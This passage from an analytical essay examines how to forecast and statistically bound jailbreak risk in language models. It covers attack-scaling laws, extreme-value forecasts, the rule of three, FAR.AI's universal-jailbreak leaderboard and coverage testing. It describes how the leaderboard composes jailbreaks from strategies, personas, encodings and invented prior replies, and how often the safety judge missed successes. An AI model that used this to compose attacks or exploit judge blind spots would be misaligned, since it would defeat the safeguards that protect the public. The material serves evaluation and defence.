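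The choice of judge sometimes mattered more than the forecasting method. For random variation against Llama 3.1 8B, the measured success rate was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. SABER's forecasts came within about a percentage point of both rates, even though the two are incompatible. Both target models are also fairly weak by current standards, and the forecasts extended to only ten times as many attempts as the data covered.

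The Beta model also assumes that every request can eventually be unlocked, so its success rate always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a fixed share of requests has p = 0 and the curve levels off below 100%. But a request with a p of one in 10,000 withstands 100 attempts 99% of the time, so 100 attempts can barely distinguish it from an impossible one. The two versions could therefore fit the same data about equally well and still predict very different success rates after a million attempts.

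### How added text can change the curve

Everything so far holds the attack fixed. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that adding a string of text designed to weaken the model's refusals can change how risk grows with the number of attempts, from slow, power-law growth (which the paper calls polynomial) to exponential growth. The paper calls this technique prompt injection, although the attacker here is the user.

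Their formula for the unbroken share after k attempts has two parts:

unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The first part, with exponent ν, is the familiar power law. The second is exponential and appears only if even the safest request in the set has some minimum chance of success above zero. In that case, μ is greater than zero and the exponential part eventually dominates. If some requests have success chances arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains.

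An added string that rarely works can still greatly increase risk over many attempts, as long as it works occasionally on every request. In the earlier example, all 1,000 attempts failed for 22% of requests. If the string raises every request's p to at least 1%, that share falls to at most 0.99^1,000, or about one request in 23,000.

Halder and colleagues tested open models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, using attack strings from GCG, the gradient-based attack, and from AutoDAN, which produces less conspicuous text. On models such as Llama 3 8B and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the unbroken share fell along the slow curve without an attack string and much faster with one. On a stronger closed model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed polynomial even with a string. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the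 model's safety training.

Polynomial and exponential growth also both appear in a model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, where the attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards an unsafe region. Growth is polynomial when the field is weak and exponential when it is strong. This shows that the explanation is coherent, but it matches the behaviour of real language models only qualitatively.

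Judging errors might account for some of the exponential growth. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100 gives every request an apparent success chance of at least 1%, which is the condition for an exponential curve. Halder and colleagues used a small open model, Mistral 7B, as the judge, and attack strings often make a model produce odd text that is hard to grade. They did reject a cruder method, which looked for stock refusal phrases, because it overestimated success. Whether or not judging errors contributed, the theory still implies that a developer who measures the curve with plain requests and extends it will get a wrong forecast if attackers later find a good string.

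The tests included no defences beyond the models' own training, and the strings were mostly general-purpose. A string built for a particular model could do more damage, but a classifier might block all the strings.

### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

Besides repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests, a model will receive a huge number of different prompts over a year of use, and its developer may want to know how effective the best of them will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate this from a small sample in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

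The method starts with the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which is the chance that sending it once produces the forbidden output. A prompt that gets a refusal almost every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. A developer can therefore learn from failed prompts by seeing how likely each one was to produce the output.

Very small probabilities are awkward to plot, so the method converts each probability p into a score:

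score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A p of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 100 becomes −1.53, and one in two becomes 0.37. The score always rises with p.

The next step is to rank the prompts and plot the score of each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Among 1,000 prompts, the share is one in 1,000 for the best prompt and one in 100 for the tenth best. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and ignore the rest:

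log(share of prompts at or above a score) = A × score + B

A is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the best prompt among n, they set the share to 1/n, read off the score from the line and convert it back into a probability. Solving for the score gives −(log n + B)/A. (The paper prints a minus sign before B, which does not follow from the line above it.)

A straight line on this plot has a simple meaning. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so the factor is 1.5, and the forecast continues like this:

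| Number of prompts | Chance that the best one works on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

In this case, sending 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have produced no successful attack. But among a million prompts, one is forecast to work often enough for an attacker to use by hand.

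We expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate things like the worst flood in a century. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample tends towards one of three standard forms. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how predictably language models improve with more training, so it is an informed guess that needs experimental support.

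From the same line they calculate two other quantities. One is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other, which they call aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one forbidden output when people send n prompts once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts with a different p each time. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt works reliably.

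### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers drew small test sets from these prompts and checked the forecasts against much larger sets.

For comparison, they used a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it. Its estimates for the most dangerous prompts therefore depend mainly on ordinary ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

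| Forecast | Outcome measured | Extreme-value error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | One exact harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | A key word within that sentence | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk over 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | One exact harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Best of 1,000 to 10,000 prompts, with sampled replies | The key word anywhere in a reply | 0.17 | Too few data to fit |

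In the first test, the extreme-value forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the extreme-value method tends to overestimate the risk.

According to the paper's introduction, 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were accurate to within a factor of ten. This is the paper's best-known figure, but the detailed results cover test sets of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 prompts, not 900, so it is unclear which forecasts it summarises. The 72% figure is safer to quote for the method in general.

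Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Larger test sets cut the average error from roughly 2 powers of ten with 100 prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000.

The last row of the table is closest to a real jailbreak, because the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for useful content. In cases where no test prompt worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this correctly 75% of the time. The test covered only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only went up to 10,000 prompts. Checking for a key word is also a crude way to tell whether instructions are useful.

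Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasts on a practical decision, whether a red team with a fixed budget should generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were useful for planning but not precise. They picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

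Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many samples unless the tester can see token probabilities. With 100 replies per prompt, a prompt that works one time in 10,000 will usually produce no successes, so its estimated probability will be zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this with importance sampling. The tester steers a model towards harmful replies, then corrects for how much more likely the steering made them. This method is easier for developers to use than for outsiders, who usually cannot calculate the correction. An outsider testing a well-protected system may get only zero counts, which leave no line to fit.

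*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its worst risk scores become more accurate. The resulting model is not necessarily safer, but a developer could at least plan for its risks.

### Where the prompts come from

All of these forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the source to later work. Feng and colleagues warn that their a and b describe one set of requests, one attack and one judge, and may change if any of these changes.

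*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies, and how often the ten open ones get stuck repeating themselves. Each stage of its method finds a level of severity that a fixed share of prompts reaches, then searches near those prompts for worse ones. If the share is one in ten and the search reaches the target severity after four stages, the estimated probability is about one in 10,000. Such an estimate can take as few as 200 queries.

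Eshra and colleagues make the probability well defined by generating prompts with a second model, which turns random numbers into tokens. Changing that second model substantially changed the estimates, so they describe their figures as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They did not test jailbreaks, but the same problem applies to any probability calculated over a chosen set of prompts.

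Jones and colleagues hope that past traffic or a small public trial can supply representative prompts. This seems reasonable for accidental failures by ordinary users, but less so for attackers, who have little reason to show the developer their best ideas in a trial.

### Whether the curve continues

A forecast also assumes that the curve keeps the same shape beyond the measured range. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most about three powers of ten. They suggest that reaching billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation". The extension looks short on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six powers of ten, twice the range of their longest tests. Kazdan and colleagues are more cautious about their own work. They cannot measure success chances below one in 10,000 with their data, and they note that leading developers need forecasts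 several powers of ten beyond anything they tested.

The most worrying possibility is a rare technique that behaves unlike the others. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores will show no sign of it. Yet ten million prompts from the same source would include about 100 that use it. Universal jailbreaks may well be like this, since they tend to depend more on new ideas than on slight improvements to old ones.

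### Attackers who learn

The formulas treat each attempt as a new draw, unaffected by earlier ones. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse tests to attackers who do not adapt, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks such as PAIR. SABER was tested with two attacking models trained beforehand, but neither revised its prompts in response to the target's replies.

Even slow learning greatly increases an attacker's chance of success. If p stays at 0.001, the attacker has a 33% chance of succeeding within 400 attempts. If p starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% of its current value after every failure, the chance is over 99%. The first few dozen attempts would look almost the same in both cases, so the developer could not use early data to distinguish them.

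Real attackers learn, and in the test by Wallace and colleagues, refining one attack worked better than making independent attempts. A forecast based on independent attempts therefore describes a fairly weak attacker. A high forecast can show that a system is already vulnerable, because a better attacker could presumably do at least as well, but a low forecast does not put an upper bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

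## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

Testers often fail to break the best-defended models, which leaves them no successes to extrapolate from. These failures are still evidence that a model is hard to break, because an easily broken one would probably have broken during the test. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them.

### The rule of three

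As before, N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with N failures in a row, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × log(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the solution is approximately

p = 3/N

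If the true success rate were higher than 3/N, N failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/N a 95% upper confidence bound, and they call this shortcut for calculating it the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a true death rate of 3%, and the same arithmetic applies to failed attacks.

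| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound on the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. Showing that a system fails on no more than one in a billion prompts would take three billion unsuccessful attempts.

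Public test sets are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them and calculates how often each would miss a real problem. If a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000, the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set will produce no harmful replies 73% of the time. Cutting that figure to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. Seven of the eight are big enough to catch a failure rate of one in 100.

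### Testing for normal use

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered how anyone could show that a computer on an airliner would fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, a common requirement at the time. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

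T/(T + t)

After software runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Showing an even chance that it will last another billion hours would take a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer who already had strong reasons to trust the software could stop testing much sooner, but their confidence would come almost entirely from those reasons.

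These calculations describe future use only if the test resembles future use. Software engineers describe use with an operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs that a system receives. The chance that the next input causes a failure is

sum over all inputs x of (probability that x occurs) × (probability that x causes a failure)

The second factor is either 0 or 1 in a simple program and is the elicitation probability in a language model. Two groups of users can see very different failure rates from the same system because they send different inputs.

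Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses an old study of IBM software to show why the profile matters. About a third of the software's faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A program with many known bugs can therefore still be reliable.

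A run of failed attacks can put a bound on failures in use only if the testers draw their inputs from the operational profile, the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the judge recognises a failure when one occurs. All four conditions are hard to meet for a language model under attack.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Suppose one odd message makes the detective-novel chatbot name the murderer, and ordinary readers send it once in ten million messages. This failure is the equivalent of a 5,000-year fault, and a test based on normal use would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers the message can send it whenever they like. If they post it online, it may become one of the most common messages the chatbot receives. The failure will then have changed the operational profile, so the old test will no longer reflect how people use the chatbot.

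Reliability researchers do not claim to have solved this. Zhao treats security as a separate claim that needs its own threat analysis. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that security, unlike reliability, cannot be studied in a world without malicious users.

Testers could draw their prompts from real attacks instead of normal use. The bound would then cover attackers who keep choosing prompts in the same way, but not those who change methods. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports attacks on a Llama model protected by a defence called SAGE. With 100 tries per request, random variation in spelling and capitals succeeded on only 3% of requests, while another family of attack succeeded on 67%. Someone who tested only the first attack would have thought the model very safe.

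### Similar prompts count for less

The N in 3/N is the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of prompts. Suppose the publisher sends the chatbot 1,000 messages, made by inserting 20 names into each of 50 templates. If the name makes no difference, all 20 messages from a template succeed or fail together. The publisher has then run only 50 independent trials, so the upper bound is 6% rather than 0.3%.

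Most cases lie in between. Testers can estimate how strongly their results cluster only if some attacks succeed, because 1,000 failures look the same whether or not the trials were independent. If every attack fails, testers have to justify independence from the way they built the test.

Trials that share conditions may also not be independent. Zhao's examples are stored context, cached replies and requests that take the same route through a company's servers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume independence only when each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They warn that agents break this assumption because one step affects the next.

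### Each update restarts the count

A developer who makes 1,000 attempts on each monthly version of a model has, at the end of the year, only 1,000 attempts on the current version. The other 11,000 were on older versions, and their results may not carry over. A change to the system prompt, the filters or the document search can create a new version, as can a change to the model itself.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software less reliable, with no limit on how much. The only way they see to regain full confidence is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A developer who blocks a newly reported jailbreak has probably made the system safer, but can't assume the old bound still holds.

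Finding and fixing failures also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent failures tend to appear first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures. By the 130th failure, total testing time had grown nearly 12-fold, but that estimate had risen less than fourfold.

Computers have since made long tests much easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and concluded that the number of trials was no longer always the main obstacle. Once testers can run enormous numbers of trials, their confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the judge work correctly.

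### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) is the best public example of a large search that found nothing. It tested four companies' leading models for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

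The attacks were built from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, public code and online communities. Each attack uses one of 23 core strategies to carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a document. It can also include any of 21 additions, such as a persona or invented earlier replies; one of 17 format changes, such as an encoding; and one of six fixed follow-up messages. These techniques combine into more than 100 million valid attacks.

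The team drew 1,000 attacks at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500, also spread evenly, using the additions that tended to work in practice. All the attacks were static. The team left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much.

The 360 harmful requests came in two equal halves. One half asked for specific technical information with few legitimate uses, without stating any harmful intent. A language model wrote these requests, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful. Trying every attack on every request would have been very expensive, so Timm and colleagues used a filter with three stages, applied separately to each model and domain:

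| Stage | Requests per domain | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 successes |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 successes |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 successes |

A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three tests.

The results split the models into two groups.

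| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

The two models that Timm and colleagues failed to jailbreak did not face an easier test than the others. Both were first screened at a medium reasoning setting, which probably made them slightly easier to jailbreak than they would have been at the high setting used for Grok and Gemini. Every plain request to Fable 5, with no attack applied, was blocked before the model wrote anything.

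A search that finds no universal jailbreak may still have found failures. A subheading in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), states that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". But when the team sent plain requests ten times each, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 36 technical cyber requests at least once. An attack that unlocked half the requests in a domain would also have counted as unsuccessful.

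### Where the $14,200 comes from

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also use a more elaborate estimate:

cost ≈ price per query × attacks tried × queries per attack

The formula assumes that an attacker first tries each attack on eight requests. The attacker then tests those that work on at least four of them on 103 requests, which is enough to show with reasonable confidence that an attack meets the 75% threshold. The formula gives a higher estimate of the effort needed if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because a search is more likely to miss ten versions of one trick than ten different tricks.

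The two methods can give very different cost estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber requests at $24, while the longer formula gives $206. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

If the search finds no successful attacks, the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three and set the number of successes to 3 instead of zero. A thousand failed attacks then imply that an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average, or about $14,200 at FAR.AI's prices.

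The $14,200 figure is probably rougher than it looks. It is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula depends on each model's prices. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the eight-request screen and runs the full test on every attack, even though skipping the screen should multiply the cost by about 13 if almost no attacks pass it. The figure seems to be a common cap for the whole test rather than a measurement of any one model.

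FAR.AI's claim of a hundredfold gap compares an average for Grok with a bound for Fable 5. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three in comparisons can mix incompatible methods in this way. About 6.3% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with at most 0.3% for Fable 5, so the counts alone only support a gap of at least twentyfold. That is still a large difference, and the ranking of the two models looks secure.

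### How much could the search have missed?

FAR.AI's counts and error rates allow some calculations that it did not publish itself, starting with how many attacks might still work. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that succeed. In a space of 10^8 combinations, up to about 300,000 could therefore be universal jailbreaks. This figure is approximate because the team drew equally from each core strategy, and some strategies may allow more combinations than others. The true number could also be zero.

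The size of the space does not affect the percentage. A thousand independent draws give a bound of 0.3% whether there are a million combinations or a trillion, just as an opinion poll needs about the same number of people in a small country as in a large one. But the number of jailbreaks that could remain grows with the space.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200, but their formula estimates an attacker's average cost. If 0.3% of attacks work, about 63% of attackers who try them in random order will succeed before reaching that average. One in ten will succeed within 35 attacks, spending roughly $1,500.

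A skilled attacker would not choose attacks at random. The expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok, and 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert's 500 failures against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore stronger evidence of robustness than the failures of random attacks. If the 500 were independent trials, they would limit the success rate of attacks chosen in this way to 0.6%. But one person chose them all and reused the same additions, so they probably count as far fewer than 500 independent trials.

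Expert and random attacks tended to find the same weak points. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the domains of the two models that broke. This is some evidence that a random search can show where an expert would succeed, although nobody can check the pattern on models that never broke.

### Could the judge have hidden a jailbreak?

To check the judge, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies and rechecked every label that differed from the judge's verdict. After this review, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels on 89% of the replies. The judge wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

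Misses matter a lot when an attack has to reach 75%. If they were spread evenly, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fail the last stage, reaching 54 successes out of 72 only about one time in six. To score 75% on average, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests.

In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score only 67% on average. This might help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in that domain. It can't be the full explanation, because ten of the expert-chosen attacks passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The judge's misses were therefore probably concentrated on certain requests or kinds of reply, and would have lowered some jailbreaks' scores much less than others'.

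Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models. The judge's miss rate was indeed similar for the two weaker models, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. For the two companies with stronger models, the team checked replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the models on the leaderboard. Human reviewers first labelled five of GPT-5.5's replies as successful attacks, all of which the judge had missed. On a second reading, without seeing the earlier labels, reviewers decided that none of the five was a success. With no successful attacks on either model, the team could not measure how often the judge would miss one.

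The judge probably did not miss hundreds of jailbreaks of Fable 5, since it caught hundreds of Grok and Gemini despite its mistakes. It could have missed a few, which matters because an attacker needs only one.

### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which is a better use of the test than the dollar bound. Under the standard, a company should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets help with the most dangerous requests. Other companies have already described and deployed defences that work against these attacks, so a model that fails, as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, is clearly behind the best current practice.

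Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. FAR.AI states in its announcement that its result for the two models it did not break "is not a certificate of safety". The organisation deliberately held some attacks back, tested only through a chat interface and did not check whether the harmful replies were accurate. Its cost figures assume that the attacker already has its software.

The leaderboard's most important limit is probably that it omits adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues expect these to work better on well-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. One method they left out is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Zhu and colleagues found could evade Anthropic's classifiers. The leaderboard therefore can't replace the longer, adaptive tests that government red teams run.

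The results also apply only to the versions tested. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the ten biology jailbreaks disappeared, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. By December 2026, the testing firm Gray Swan was already reporting on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI's zero counts from July are a reason to expect these newer models to resist the same attacks, but they don't bound the risk for either model.

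### A different source of prompts

FAR.AI's 0.3% is a share of its own pool of attacks, and another pool could give a very different figure. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, measured how large this effect can be. Eshra and colleagues had earlier estimated how often models write extremely long replies, using a method that turned random numbers into strings of rare characters from several alphabets. The new study used the same search method but turned the random numbers into rough English with a model trained to generate text from noise.

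The table gives the estimated chance that a prompt produces a reply of at least 20,000 tokens for six of the ten models.

| Model | Strings of rare characters | Rough English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 0.37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.0% | 0.21% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.6% | At most 0.001% |

The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose about elevenfold, while the one for Mistral fell by a factor of more than 40. Comparisons between models changed too. With the strings of rare characters, Sonnet 4.6 seemed about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to write an extremely long reply, but with rough English the two were about equally likely to do so.

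Very long replies waste computing power but are not harmful in the way a jailbreak is, and the effect could be larger or smaller for harmful content. For the rare-character strings, Al-Lawati and colleagues had only one published run to compare with. They caution that their English prompts read like generic text and do not represent what real users send, so neither column is an estimate of risk in deployment.

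In three runs on Olmo 3, the new search never found a prompt that produced a long enough reply. A tester who had used only rough English would have reported that the search found nothing and given an upper bound of about one in 100,000. With the other source of prompts, the estimate for the same model was about one in 60.

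## Can coverage testing bound the risk?

Random sampling from one source of prompts may never reach the prompts that another source would produce. Coverage testing tries to avoid this by listing in advance the parts of a system, or of its inputs, and checking that the tests reach all of them. The rule that defines the parts is called a coverage criterion.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Software engineers usually measure coverage on the program itself. Statement coverage is the percentage of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage also requires the tests to make each "if" condition true at least once and false at least once. Path coverage counts whole routes through the program. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, describe it as one of the most powerful and resource-intensive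 criteria. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has about a billion paths.

Full statement coverage guarantees that every statement ran at least once during testing, but not that every statement is correct. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship. A test with any other number in that field would presumably have run the same division without error, so tests with full coverage could still have missed the fault.

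Researchers disagree about whether higher coverage goes with better software. Yan and colleagues think experiments have largely proved the link, but *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites work that found little correlation between code coverage and finding defects.

### Testing combinations of settings

Some faults appear only when two or more conditions hold at once. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing each setting separately could miss this fault. Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, tries every combination of values for every group of t settings, so 2-way testing would catch it.

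The method rests on evidence that most faults involve few settings, much of it from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reviewed failures in several kinds of software. Testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the faults in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same limit of six for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

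This makes testing much cheaper. Suppose a device has 20 settings with ten possible values each, which gives 10^20 combinations in total. With k settings and v values each, the number of t-way combinations is

C(k, t) × v^t

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t settings from k. For t = 4, this is 4,845 × 10,000, or 48,450,000. But each test gives a value to all 20 settings, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. Perfectly efficient tests would therefore need only v^t = 10,000 runs. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

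If no failure needs more than four conditions, those 20,000 tests are as good as trying all 10^20 combinations. Kuhn and colleagues also require that each setting have a small number of discrete values and that the software not depend on complex sequences of events. For a setting with a continuous range, such as temperature, testers divide the range into classes and assume that if the software works for one value in a class, it works for the others. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the method "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it can't guarantee to find every defect.

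The evidence has gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. On software for a NASA spacecraft, testing pairs of conditions found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. The data also describe failures that testers and users ran into, while an attacker looks for ones nobody has seen yet.

Coverage testing can bound the risk from prompt attacks only if four conditions hold. Testers must be able to divide the space of prompts into cells in advance, the model must respond similarly to prompts in the same cell, failures must depend on only a few interacting factors, and higher coverage must reveal more failures.

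### Counting neurons

Statement coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the percentage of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same test covers 67% of the neurons with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

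Yan and colleagues explain why neurons may be a poor substitute for statements. When a test executes a new statement, it exercises a new part of the program's functionality. Activating a new neuron may not do this, because a network's behaviour may depend on the pattern of activation across all its neurons.

Early tests that aimed for high neuron coverage found errors, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that this was probably due to the search methods, which were designed to find errors anyway. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 100 image classifiers and found that increasing coverage did not make them more robust. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Of their 64 results, only two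 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and finding errors, while 33 showed a negative one.

Those networks handled images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested a range of criteria on language models and found that inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than random noise did. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more errors, though the paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. The criteria were much better at measuring how varied a test set was, succeeding in most of the 33 configurations.

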